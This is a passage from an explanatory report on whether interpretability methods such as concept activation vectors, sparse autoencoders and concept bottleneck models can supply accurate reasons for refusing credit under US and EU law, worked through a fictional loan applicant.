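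Names can be much better for carefully selected units. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 units and predicted whether each would respond to a given passage. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of the 30 passages. But the researchers had drawn these units from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about a typical unit. A lender can't select units this way, because the unit that did most to raise the photographer's score might have a poor name.

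A plausible name also doesn't show that the original network learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues report that earlier researchers obtained plausible descriptions even for autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. All these tests check only when a unit is active, so a name can be accurate even if the unit has no effect on the refusal score.

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, describe activations in text without using a list of units. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), one adapted copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. A description that allows the activation to be rebuilt may still not explain the decision. The method also needs copies of the studied model that can read and write text, so it would not work unchanged on the fictional lender's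 network, which outputs only a number.

### Whether a second run finds the same units

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same network can produce different units. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this random start. The two runs shared 30 percent of their units for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some units that appeared in only one run had accurate names, so a single run can miss concepts that people would understand.

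Gerasimov and colleagues later trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. On average, a unit from one run reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. Most units reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The two results are not directly comparable. Both studies counted units as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other, but Paulo and Belrose applied this test to both the encoder and the decoder, and Gerasimov and colleagues applied it only to the decoder. The models and autoencoders also differed, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders.

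Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable units mattered less. Removing these units barely affected GPT-2's predictions, and their descriptions more often concerned superficial patterns such as word fragments. But the units were not simply noise, since together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, although each run divided it differently.

In a credit model, one run might produce units for "clients pay late" and "no income in summer", and another might divide the same accounts into "short gaps" and "long gaps". The reasons given to the photographer would then depend on which run the lender used, even though her data and the network's decision were the same.

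The lender could avoid this by keeping only units that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built autoencoders from such units, and these reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders did. But the unstable units in their experiments were also active less often, so by discarding such units the lender might lose a pattern that rarely matters across all applicants but is the main reason for one refusal.

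### An experiment with credit data

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to tables, including a well-known German data set of 1,000 credit applicants. Their model, XNNTab, calculates its output as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's units, so each unit's contribution is easy to see. An algorithm then labels the units with rules about the original features.

The rules are short but incomplete. In the income data set that Pendyala and Choi also used, one unit's rule was "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24.5 hours a week". It covered only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activated the unit. If a lender gave this rule as a reason, it would be false for three quarters of them, and a lender could not lawfully count an applicant's sex against her. The 15 rules that Elhadri and colleagues list for this data set each cover between 24 and 82 percent of the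 people who strongly activate the corresponding unit.

For the credit data, an average of 19 units were active for each applicant, and each rule had about three conditions. A full explanation would contain more than 50 conditions, far more than the four reasons the CFPB considers useful. The lender could list only the units with the largest contributions, but it would still need an accurate name for each.

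XNNTab also predicted credit outcomes no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature a weight, as a scorecard does. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, XNNTab scored 0.700 and logistic regression scored 0.701. A lender with a similar table could use logistic regression and would not have to name any units, because the features already have names.

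## Models built to decide through named concepts

Concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders search for concepts in a network that learned without them. A lender could instead build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this design on knee X-rays and bird photographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. It consists of two functions:

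ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the final prediction. The concept predictor, g, is usually a large neural network, while f can be as simple as a weighted sum. A developer can convert an ordinary network design to this form by giving one layer one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept.

### A refusal with three concepts

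Suppose the fictional lender replaces its network with a bottleneck model. g uses the photographer's 1,800 transactions to estimate how likely each of three concepts is to apply to her. The final layer multiplies each estimate by a weight, then adds the results and a constant.

| Concept | Prediction | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Frequent overdrafts | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
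| Rising card debt | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Constant | | | −3.35 |
| Total | | | −0.99 |

The lender converts the total into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^0.99), or 0.27. It refuses her because this is above its limit of 0.20, which corresponds to a total of about −1.39. Irregular income contributed the most.

The table closely resembles a scorecard. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains that in a conventional scorecard, each category of a feature has a value, which the lender multiplies by a fitted weight. The photographer's three values, however, are predictions rather than recorded data.

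A person can also intervene by correcting a concept, and the model then recomputes its decision. If the photographer proves that the overdrafts were someone else's, a loan officer can set "frequent overdrafts" to 0. The total falls to −1.44 and the probability to 0.19, so the lender approves the loan. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of ten concepts on the X-rays reduced the model's typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on an arthritis scale of 0 to 3.

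When a model uses many concepts, the order in which people correct them matters. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which halving the error took 12 corrections when people started with the concepts whose predictions were least certain, and 43 when they went in random order.

### Three ways of training

All three training methods need past cases with known concepts and known outcomes. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

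loss = (error in the outcome) + λ × (error in the concepts)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts accurately. If λ is too small, the model shifts its concept predictions towards whatever helps to predict the outcome. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the final predictions slightly worse. The final layer had evidently learned to use something other than the concepts.

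### The argument that the concepts are the factors

For a lender in the United States, the attraction of this design is a short legal argument:

1. The reasons for a refusal must relate to the factors actually scored.
2. The final layer scores only the concepts.
3. The concepts are therefore the factors, and the lender may state them as reasons.

The first premise comes from the official comments on Regulation B, and Shanklin and colleagues find further support for it in the notices' purpose of preventing discrimination. Someone who takes "factor" to mean a recorded input could object that the lender still fed transactions into the system as a whole. The lender can answer that g only prepares the data, like a clerk who counts overdrafts, and that scoring begins with f. This answer is fairly convincing if the lender trains the two parts separately and keeps the concept values on file. The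 lender cannot give the same answer for a concept that an analyst finds afterwards in an ordinary network.

The second premise is true in the sense that f receives only three numbers. But the argument holds only if those numbers also represent the concepts they are labeled with.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose another freelancer has the same income gaps, overdrafts and card debt as the photographer, but rarely flies. In the lender's past data, people who often bought airline tickets defaulted more. During joint training, g learned to output 0.90 for people with irregular incomes who flew often and 0.60 for those who didn't.

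The second freelancer's irregular income therefore contributes 0.90 instead of 1.35. Her total is −1.44, and the lender approves her. The photographer's letter cites irregular income, which both women have, although the airline tickets caused the different decisions. An accuracy check would not reveal this, because any prediction above 0.5 counts as a correct "yes".

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it recognise men. A credit model could encode a proxy for sex or national origin in the concept "irregular income" in the same way.

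Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose a measure in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For each concept, they calculate

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y. I(c, y) is how much of this uncertainty the true concept removes, and I(ĉ, y) is how much the predicted concept removes. If knowing who actually has an irregular income removes 10 percent of the uncertainty about default, and the model's prediction of irregular income removes 15 percent, the leakage is 0.05. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another.

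*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler definition, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. A lender could estimate this by training several final layers on the true concepts and comparing the accuracy of the best one with that of its own model.

### How much leakage researchers find

Two models can have similar accuracy but differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same synthetic tabular dataset. The models predicted the concepts with 99.3 and 99.5 percent accuracy and the outcome with 99.0 and 99.1 percent. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model did as well as a final layer trained on the true concepts, while the second did 30 percentage points worse.

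They also found that removing some of the relevant concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum as the final layer when the true relationship was more complicated increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is awkward for lenders, because the weighted sum makes each concept's contribution easy to read.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the outcome-related leakage score for four designs, each trained once. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from the concepts. A lender that chose a model by this score alone could choose one that doesn't use its concepts to make decisions.

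### Remedies and a defence of leakage

The most reliable way to reduce leakage is to train the two parts independently and round every concept to yes or no before passing it on. Both freelancers would then get a 1 for irregular income, and the lender would treat them alike. Raising λ also helps but, according to Parisini and colleagues, does not eliminate leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a component during training that predicts each internal representation from its concept alone.

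Rounding lowers accuracy if the concepts leave out something important. In the bird data, the true concepts determined the species, but after Parisini and colleagues removed some of them, the best accuracy fell to 84 percent. If no final layer can predict well enough from the true concepts, and no further labelled concepts are available, they advise against using a concept-based model. Lenders may often face this problem, since three concepts are unlikely to capture everything in 1,800 transactions that helps predict default.

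*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that real sets of concepts are almost always incomplete, so useful models need a way to use other information. Espinosa Zarlenga gave one model 22 bird concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers, and trained it to perform well when people correct the concepts. It identified 73.3 percent of the birds, while a model without leakage identified 47.6 percent. The two models seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs the first model weighted most heavily for a species were also in the second model's top five.

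This is a good defence for a birdwatching app, where a partial explanation is better than none, but it is much weaker for a letter refusing credit. The model without leakage is less accurate, but its final layer scores only named concepts. The other model's final layer also scores 500 unnamed numbers. Any of them might be a principal reason for the refusal, and the lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason.

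Correcting concepts can also increase such a model's error. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested similar models with 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Although the models' training had included fully corrected cases, the average error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2 percent of these sequences. An additional training penalty reduced the share to 51.4 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The increases in error were small on average, but a loan officer will usually correct only one or two concepts, so the lender should test the effects of partial corrections.

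### Who explains the concept?

Even without leakage, the table of contributions explains only f. It does not explain why the model gave the photographer 0.90 for irregular income, because that score comes from g, which is as hard to read as the network it replaced.

American law may not require an answer, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. But the reason it gives must be accurate. If g outputs 0.90 for irregular income when a person's clients paid every month, a letter citing "irregular income" would be false, even though the final layer did use that number. European law goes further and requires an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the photographer's data, which include the step from transactions to concepts.

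A single error in the data can also affect several concepts. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide to AI in financial services, describes a similar difficulty with a model's intermediate quantities. If several of them depend on the same facts, such as total debt, it is hard to tell how any one fact affected the prediction. The stranger's overdraft fees might have raised the photographer's predictions for both overdrafts and card debt. An officer who set only "frequent overdrafts" to 0 would then leave the card debt prediction uncorrected. It would be safer to delete the fees and rerun the whole model.

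One solution is to define the concept by a rule the photographer can check, such as "no client payment in at least four of 24 months". But a few lines of ordinary code can apply that rule without error, so the lender doesn't need a neural network to predict the concept.

That does not work for the Florida insurer, because nobody can write a simple rule that finds moss in 480,000 colour values. A bottleneck model with the concepts "moss", "missing shingles" and "overhanging branches" would suit its photographs much better than it suits bank statements. The retired teacher could check the prediction by looking at her roof. The insurer could also set "moss" to 0 to find out whether cleaning the roof would change its decision before she paid for it.

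### Labels, accuracy and bottlenecks added later

Training g requires examples labelled with each concept. A lender with 100,000 past borrowers and three concepts would need 300,000 labels, although rules could supply some of them. Good concepts can partly offset this work by reducing the number of training cases needed. On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues matched an ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training cases.

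The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model did no worse than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 compared with 0.44. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5 percent, the jointly trained model 19.9 percent and the independently trained model 24.0 percent. Independent training, which best prevents leakage, therefore reduced accuracy more than joint training did. The X-ray result is probably a poor guide to credit decisions, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade that the model predicts, while no list of concepts defines who will default.

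Building concepts into a model makes them easier to read from it. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers, as the CAV method does, to look for bird concepts in an ordinary network. The classifiers got 9 percent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models.

Developers can avoid most of the labelling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the concepts and an image-text model rates how well each photograph matches each one. The Florida insurer could try this, but the method does not apply directly to bank transactions. Parisini and colleagues also warn that models built this way work like sequentially trained ones, which are known to leak.

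*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that one layer of a trained network can also be turned into a bottleneck with a small number of labelled examples. The result is a new model, which may decide some cases differently from the original network. A lender that wants to cite the new model's concepts as reasons must therefore make its decisions with that model instead of the original.

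Some developers recover lost accuracy with a side channel, which passes extra information to the final layer. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) lists several versions. If a lender uses a side channel, the second premise of the legal argument is no longer true, as with Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 numbers.

### The case for readable models

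A readable model with named features avoids many of these difficulties. If the software counts the months without a client payment and a scorecard gives points for that count, the letter can state a factor that the lender certainly scored. This approach requires no concept labels and rules out leakage. FinRegLab notes that explaining a complex model afterwards raises the further question of when to trust the explanation.

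The main objection to readable models is that they predict less well. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. A 4-point gain would raise it from, say, 0.75 to 0.79, which could matter to a large lender and to applicants whom a weaker model would wrongly refuse.

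Explainable boosting machines, like scorecards, are readable models. They learn a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. A lender can plot the curve for "months without income" and read off how much that feature contributed to the photographer's score. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that, in tests from 2023, these models performed about as well as the complex ensembles that credit modellers often use.

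Neural networks are easier to justify when the data are raw transactions. Even then, the gain can be small, as it was at Nubank, though it may still be worth a lot of money to a bank of that size. The case for readable models is therefore strong for ordinary loan applications and weaker for applicants who have bank transactions but little credit history. It does not apply to photographs.

Even with a readable model, the ranking of the reasons for a decision depends on the comparison group. A named feature, such as a postcode, can also act as a proxy for race.

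### Neural networks that summarise monthly histories

A middle course is to let a neural network learn how to summarise a history, but restrict it to summaries that people can understand. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) uses two main ones:

level this month = α × level last month + g₁(this month's value)

peak = the larger of the previous peak and g₂(this month's value)

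The network learns α, which lies between 0 and 1, and the functions g₁ and g₂. If α is 0.5 and both functions leave the values unchanged, card balances of 100, 200 and 400 produce levels of 100, 250 and 525, and a final peak of 400. A letter could describe the level as "high recent card balances" and the peak as "highest card balance".

Tan requires the score to be monotone, which here means that a higher balance in any month can never lower the estimated risk. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) reports that this requirement lowered AUC by less than 0.0017 in artificial tests.

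Tan tested the summaries on several real data sets, including one of 458,913 American Express customers with up to 13 monthly statements each. The summaries added nothing when the model could freely use a large set of hand-made features, and helped most when it could use only a few summaries that an auditor could check. A lender that already has good named features may therefore gain little from learning new ones.

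Some of the learned summaries are also hard to name. The version that Tan tested most thoroughly on the American Express data mixes 15 monthly histories into three numbers. A reason such as "level of a learned combination of 15 histories" is hardly specific. Another version keeps the histories separate, so its summaries would be much easier to put in a letter.

The monotone rule also excludes some of the photographer's reasons. "Rising card debt" violates it because a higher balance at the start of the period makes the rise smaller. Any measure of how much her income varies from month to month would violate it too. But in the American Express data, adding a volatility measure to a strictly monotone model improved it about as much as adding the learned summaries did.

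The lender could count the months without a client payment instead, since another such month can only raise the count. Tan's network can learn to reproduce such counts almost perfectly. It is less accurate for the longest unbroken run of bad months, with a rank correlation of 0.924, where 1 would be a perfect match. Tan solves this by adding the longest run to the model explicitly, which gives the lender another named feature.

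## A reason for one applicant and a tendency across many

A lender that keeps an ordinary network, instead of rebuilding it around named features or concepts, has to explain refusals with a post-hoc method such as TCAV. There is a simple objection to putting the result in a letter:

1. The lender must state why it refused this particular applicant.
2. A TCAV score describes a class of applicants.
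3. What is true of most members of a class can be false of one of them.
4. A TCAV score is therefore not a reason for refusing a particular applicant.

The first premise holds under both United States credit law and the GDPR. The CFPB's two example methods use group averages, but only for comparison with the applicant's own points.

The second premise follows from the definition of a TCAV score, the share of a class with a positive sensitivity S. Numbers make the third one clear. The fictional lender's score for irregular income is 0.85. One of its 200 refused applicants is a translator who went several months without pay. Her gradient is (0.7, −0.9), and the concept activation vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), so

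S = 0.7 × 0.6 + (−0.9) × 0.8 = 0.42 − 0.72 = −0.30

A small move towards irregular income would have lowered her refusal score. Perhaps she has large savings, and the network has learned that people with both income gaps and savings run established businesses. If the lender cites irregular income in all 200 letters, hers is probably wrong, and so are those of the 29 other applicants without a positive S. A higher TCAV score would mean fewer wrong letters, but the lender would still owe each applicant the actual reason for their refusal.

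The objection succeeds against TCAV scores, but it does not rule out all concept-based explanations, because the lender can calculate S separately for each applicant. The photographer's S was 0.4, so the lender could cite irregular income to her but not to the translator.

### A slope is not a contribution

A different problem with this reply is that S is a slope. It measures how fast the score would rise if the concept became slightly stronger, but the photographer wants to know how much the concept added to her score.

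Suppose part of a network outputs min(z, 2), which equals z up to 2 and stays at 2 for anything higher. Networks can easily produce such a cap, since 2 − max(0, 2 − z) needs only one ordinary unit. Three applicants might look like this:

| Applicant | z from irregular income | z from other causes | Output | Slope | Fall in output without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
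| Nurse | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Musician | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Irregular income accounts for the gardener's entire output, but his slope is zero because z is already far above the cap. A lender that relied on slopes would leave out his only reason and would cite irregular income to the nurse, whose salary arrives every month. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that a steep slope can accompany a rise in the predicted probability either from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

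They also found that ignoring the size of the slopes can give misleading results for a whole class. They trained a network to tell whether a bar in a noisy image was horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but their colour was irrelevant to the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. The slopes for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs.

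### Removing a concept from one applicant's activation

Schrouff and colleagues propose a local measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). The analyst chooses a baseline, an activation that serves as the comparison, and averages the slope on the straight line from there to the applicant's activation:

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average S between a′ and a)

Here a is the applicant's activation and a′ is the baseline. The part in square brackets measures how much more of the concept the applicant has than the baseline. For the gardener, with a baseline of z = 0, it is 5. The slope is 1 over the first two units and 0 over the other three, so it averages 0.4 and the contribution is 5 × 0.4 = 2, as it should be.

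One possible baseline is the applicant's own activation with the concept removed. The photographer's activation is (4, 5). The classifier for irregular income gives her 6.4, which is 1.4 above its threshold of 5. Subtracting 1.4 × v leaves (3.16, 3.88), which is on the boundary between irregular and regular. The lender feeds this altered activation into the later layers and measures how far the score falls. With this type of baseline, ICS is the difference between the two scores.

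If S stays at 0.4 throughout, the photographer's refusal score falls by 0.56, from −0.99 to −1.55. Her probability of default falls from 0.27 to 0.18, below the limit of 0.20. The lender could then claim that it would have approved her if this layer had represented her income as borderline instead of irregular.

That claim improves on 0.85 because it is about her, but it is easy to overstate. The effect depends on how much of the concept the lender removes. Subtracting 3.0 × v would bring her down to the nurse's level on this concept and lower the score by 1.2 instead of 0.56.

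The altered activation may also not match any set of transactions a real customer could have. When the lender instead changed her records, moving the client payments but leaving the overdraft fees, the network still gave her 0.22 and refused her. The two experiments gave different results, perhaps because the direction for irregular income also carries some information about overdrafts. The lender should therefore not rely on the activation experiment alone.

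Removing a relevant concept can also leave the score unchanged, when something else would have had the same effect. The musician's irregular income would have been enough by itself, but his output stays at 2 without it because his other problems put z at 3. A fall in the score still shows that the concept made a difference in the network.

### Comparing her with someone else

The baseline can also be a reference applicant. Suppose the lender approved a taxi driver whose activation is (3, 4), and the gradient stays at (2, −1) everywhere between his activation and the photographer's. Her activation exceeds his by (1, 1), so her refusal score is 2 − 1 = 1.0 higher. She has 1.4 more of the concept, so the lender can attribute 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 of the gap to irregular income. The other 0.44 comes from something else.

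If the lender compared the photographer with the nurse instead, irregular income would contribute 1.2. But under the same assumption about the gradient, the nurse's refusal score is 1.0 higher than the photographer's, so this comparison can't explain why the lender refused her application. The reference applicant should be someone the lender approved.

Researchers who work with images often use a neutral baseline, such as a black picture or an activation that gives a probability of 0.5. Neither idea suits credit. An account without transactions is not neutral, and 0.5 is far above most lenders' limits. For the last layer of a network with two possible outcomes, Schrouff and colleagues derive

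ICS = (v · w / ‖w‖)² × (p − 0.5)

where w is the list of weights in that layer, ‖w‖ is its length and p is the predicted probability. The squared part is never negative. Since the photographer's p is 0.27, no concept can make a positive contribution. Irregular income, overdrafts and card debt could all appear to have lowered her risk, although the lender refused her.

Contributions calculated this way need not add up to the difference in scores. If "irregular income" and "freelancer" have similar directions, the lender may count much of the same effect twice. The lender should not present the results as points on a scorecard.

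In the experiment with coloured bars, ICS did not identify colour as important. Schrouff and colleagues also describe a test for individual cases. The analyst recalculates the concept activation vector on 100 resampled sets of examples, and for each set trains ten more vectors with shuffled labels. If the vectors trained on shuffled labels often produce contributions as large as the photographer's 0.56, the lender has no good evidence for its reason. These experiments used images, so a lender would need to repeat them on transactions. It could, for instance, train a network on artificial customers whose income gaps have no effect on default.

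### Which duties call for a global account

Three studies of European law match types of explanation to legal duties. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) starts from whether the law concerns a single decision or the whole model. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) does something similar for the AI Act.

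| Duty | Account needed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision to the person affected (GDPR) | Local | Fresz and colleagues |
| Company directors' duty of care | Local | Fresz and colleagues |
| Product safety and liability | Global if possible | Fresz and colleagues |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected (AI Act, Article 86) | Local | Sovrano and colleagues |
| Instructions and human oversight (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Both | Sovrano and colleagues |
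| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11) | Global | Sovrano and colleagues |

The duty of care matters when a bank's directors use a network to help decide on a large loan. In a 2011 judgment known as ISION, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that directors who rely on an outside expert must check whether the advice is plausible. Applying this to AI, Fresz and colleagues argue that directors must examine a system's advice itself for false assumptions and missing information, though some scholars think directors need only compare it with their own experience of the market. A TCAV score would not help directors much in examining the advice, because it could be the same for a sound recommendation and a mistaken one.

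Fresz and colleagues call concept-based explanations local if they concern one image and global if they concern a whole class, but do not single them out in their recommendations. For people affected by a decision, they recommend counterfactuals together with "feature importance (or similar)". That works for a scorecard. For the photographer, whose features are 1,800 transactions, a concept's contribution could be the "similar" method.

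They doubt that counterfactuals alone tell people enough to contest a decision. The CJEU suggested in Dun & Bradstreet that a counterfactual may be sufficient, so this part of their advice now looks stricter than the law.

In all three areas they examine, Fresz and colleagues want explanations to be faithful to the model. Since most methods cannot guarantee this, they suggest using several and checking whether the results agree, although methods that agree can still all be wrong. Fresz and colleagues know of no established way to settle a disagreement like the one between the photographer's 0.18 and 0.22. They conclude that current methods do not fully meet the legal requirements.

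Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, propose a procedure for choosing an explanation method rather than a ranking of methods. Under this procedure, a company first establishes what the relevant law requires it to explain and why, then chooses a method, and finally checks the result against the law, starting over if necessary. They contrast the rights to an explanation of an individual decision with Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which require more general information about the logic of automated decisions.

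The lender can also use class-level results to inform applicants under Articles 13 and 14. When it collects their data, it could truthfully tell all applicants that irregular income usually raises the estimated risk, if it has evidence of the size of the effect as well as its direction. This notice would not mislead the translator, because "usually" allows for exceptions.

Sovrano and colleagues come closest to ranking explanation methods. They rated ten common ones from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and simplicity, then weighted the ratings by what each provision of the AI Act requires. Shapley values had the highest overall score for all three groups of provisions, scoring 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86. The study covers only methods that work on any type of model, so it leaves out TCAV, which needs a network's activations.

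Its rules still suggest how TCAV would fare. Before scoring, the researchers exclude any method whose scope does not fit the provision. They exclude plots of a feature's average effect for Article 86 because these are global, and a TCAV score would be excluded for the same reason. TCAV could qualify for technical documentation, but the researchers require explanations used there to cover the model's full rationale, and a few concepts will rarely cover it.

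The scores deserve some caution because they rest on expert judgement. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised every one. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking, but this does not test the ratings. None of the properties measures whether the features mean anything to the reader, so Shapley values would score 0.80 even for a network that reads raw transactions.

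### What bank supervisors could do with a class-level score

Product safety law will rarely help a refused borrower, but banks and their supervisors also have to look for defects in models. Fresz and colleagues note that an incomplete method can still help find them. A test that reveals only whether a model uses a protected trait may be enough to expose a fault. TCAV can help with this because it tests one concept at a time.

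The main US text on checking banks' models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed issued jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April. It replaces guidance from 2011. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from using a model, such as losses on loans to people who cannot repay.

Under the guidance, banks validate a model by examining whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it over time. For models whose theoretical basis is hard to assess, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models as more practical ways to examine the design.

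A TCAV score is a plausible interpretability measure. Suppose the lender's validators find scores of 0.85 for irregular income and 0.90 for rising card debt, but 0.20 for frequent overdrafts. Credit staff would expect overdrafts to raise the risk, so the low score is a good reason to investigate. The validators are looking for signs of trouble that they can follow up with other tests, so they do not need to know whether the result holds for the translator. They could also repeat the calculation each quarter and investigate if the score for irregular income dropped to 0.55.

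Still, they should supplement the class-level score with the average ICS, which reflects the size of effects, and break down the results by group. Suppose 150 of the 200 refused applicants are salaried and 50 are freelancers. If S is positive for 145 of the salaried applicants and 25 of the freelancers, the overall score is still 0.85, but it is 0.97 for salaried applicants and 0.50 for freelancers. The lender would then know least about the freelancers, to whom it most often cites irregular income. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues cite research showing that an explanation method can be less faithful for some groups than for others.

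The guidance gives supervisors little power to demand any of this because it sets no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank may also compare its network with another model instead of examining concepts. If the bank buys the network from a vendor, it may not have the access to activations that TCAV requires.

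The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. It covers a network that only outputs a probability of default. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) addressed other systems on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC notes in a footnote that it applies more to generative and agentic systems. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objects that it ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks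 fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. In September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide also covers generative systems (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). Like the insurance regulators who are testing common questions about AI, bank examiners could ask for concept scores without deciding whether a score is good enough to use in a letter.

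Even thorough validation of the network would not make the letters accurate, because model risk concerns financial consequences. A network that counts airline tickets against applicants might predict defaults well and earn the bank money while its letters wrongly cite irregular income. But the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Software that calculates each concept's contribution arguably fits that definition, in which case the bank would have reason to validate it too.

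The bank's validators could take 200 letters that cite irregular income, remove that concept from each applicant's activation and count how often the refusal score falls. If it falls in 190 cases, the bank should examine the other ten individually. Some of those applicants may, like the musician, have another problem that would have had the same effect. Others may have received a false reason and need a corrected letter.

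## Whether the network used the concept it is said to have used

A lender that gives "irregular income" as a reason for refusing an applicant is claiming that irregular income helped cause the refusal. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) mostly provide evidence for two weaker claims, that a layer encodes the concept and that the refusal score is sensitive to the CAV. Both claims can be true even if the network would have given the applicant the same score had her income been regular.

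### Encoded, sensitive and causal

Suppose another lender's network has a layer that produces two numbers. The first rises with gaps in a customer's income, and the second rises with purchases of airline tickets. The later layers ignore the first number and add the second to the refusal score, so the gradient is (0, 1) for every applicant. In the lender's examples, people with irregular incomes also fly more often, and the classifier produces the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then the same for everyone:

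S = 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

The TCAV score is 1, although gaps in income have no effect on anybody's score.

| Claim | Test | Result for this network |
|---|---|---|
| The layer encodes irregular income | Train a classifier on the activations | True |
| The score is sensitive to the CAV | Calculate S | True |
| Irregular income raised the score | Change only the gaps in income | False |

An accurate notice seems to need the third claim, since under Regulation B a lender may cite only factors it "actually considered or scored". The notice must also state the principal reasons for the refusal, and a fact that had no influence on the refusal is not one of them. That holds even if a lender argues that a network considers whatever it encodes, just as loan officers consider many facts that do not sway them.

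In real networks, too, encoding a concept can be separate from using it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that two families of language models used separate circuits (groups of connected units) to encode a concept and to generate text.

### A court model without its legal concepts

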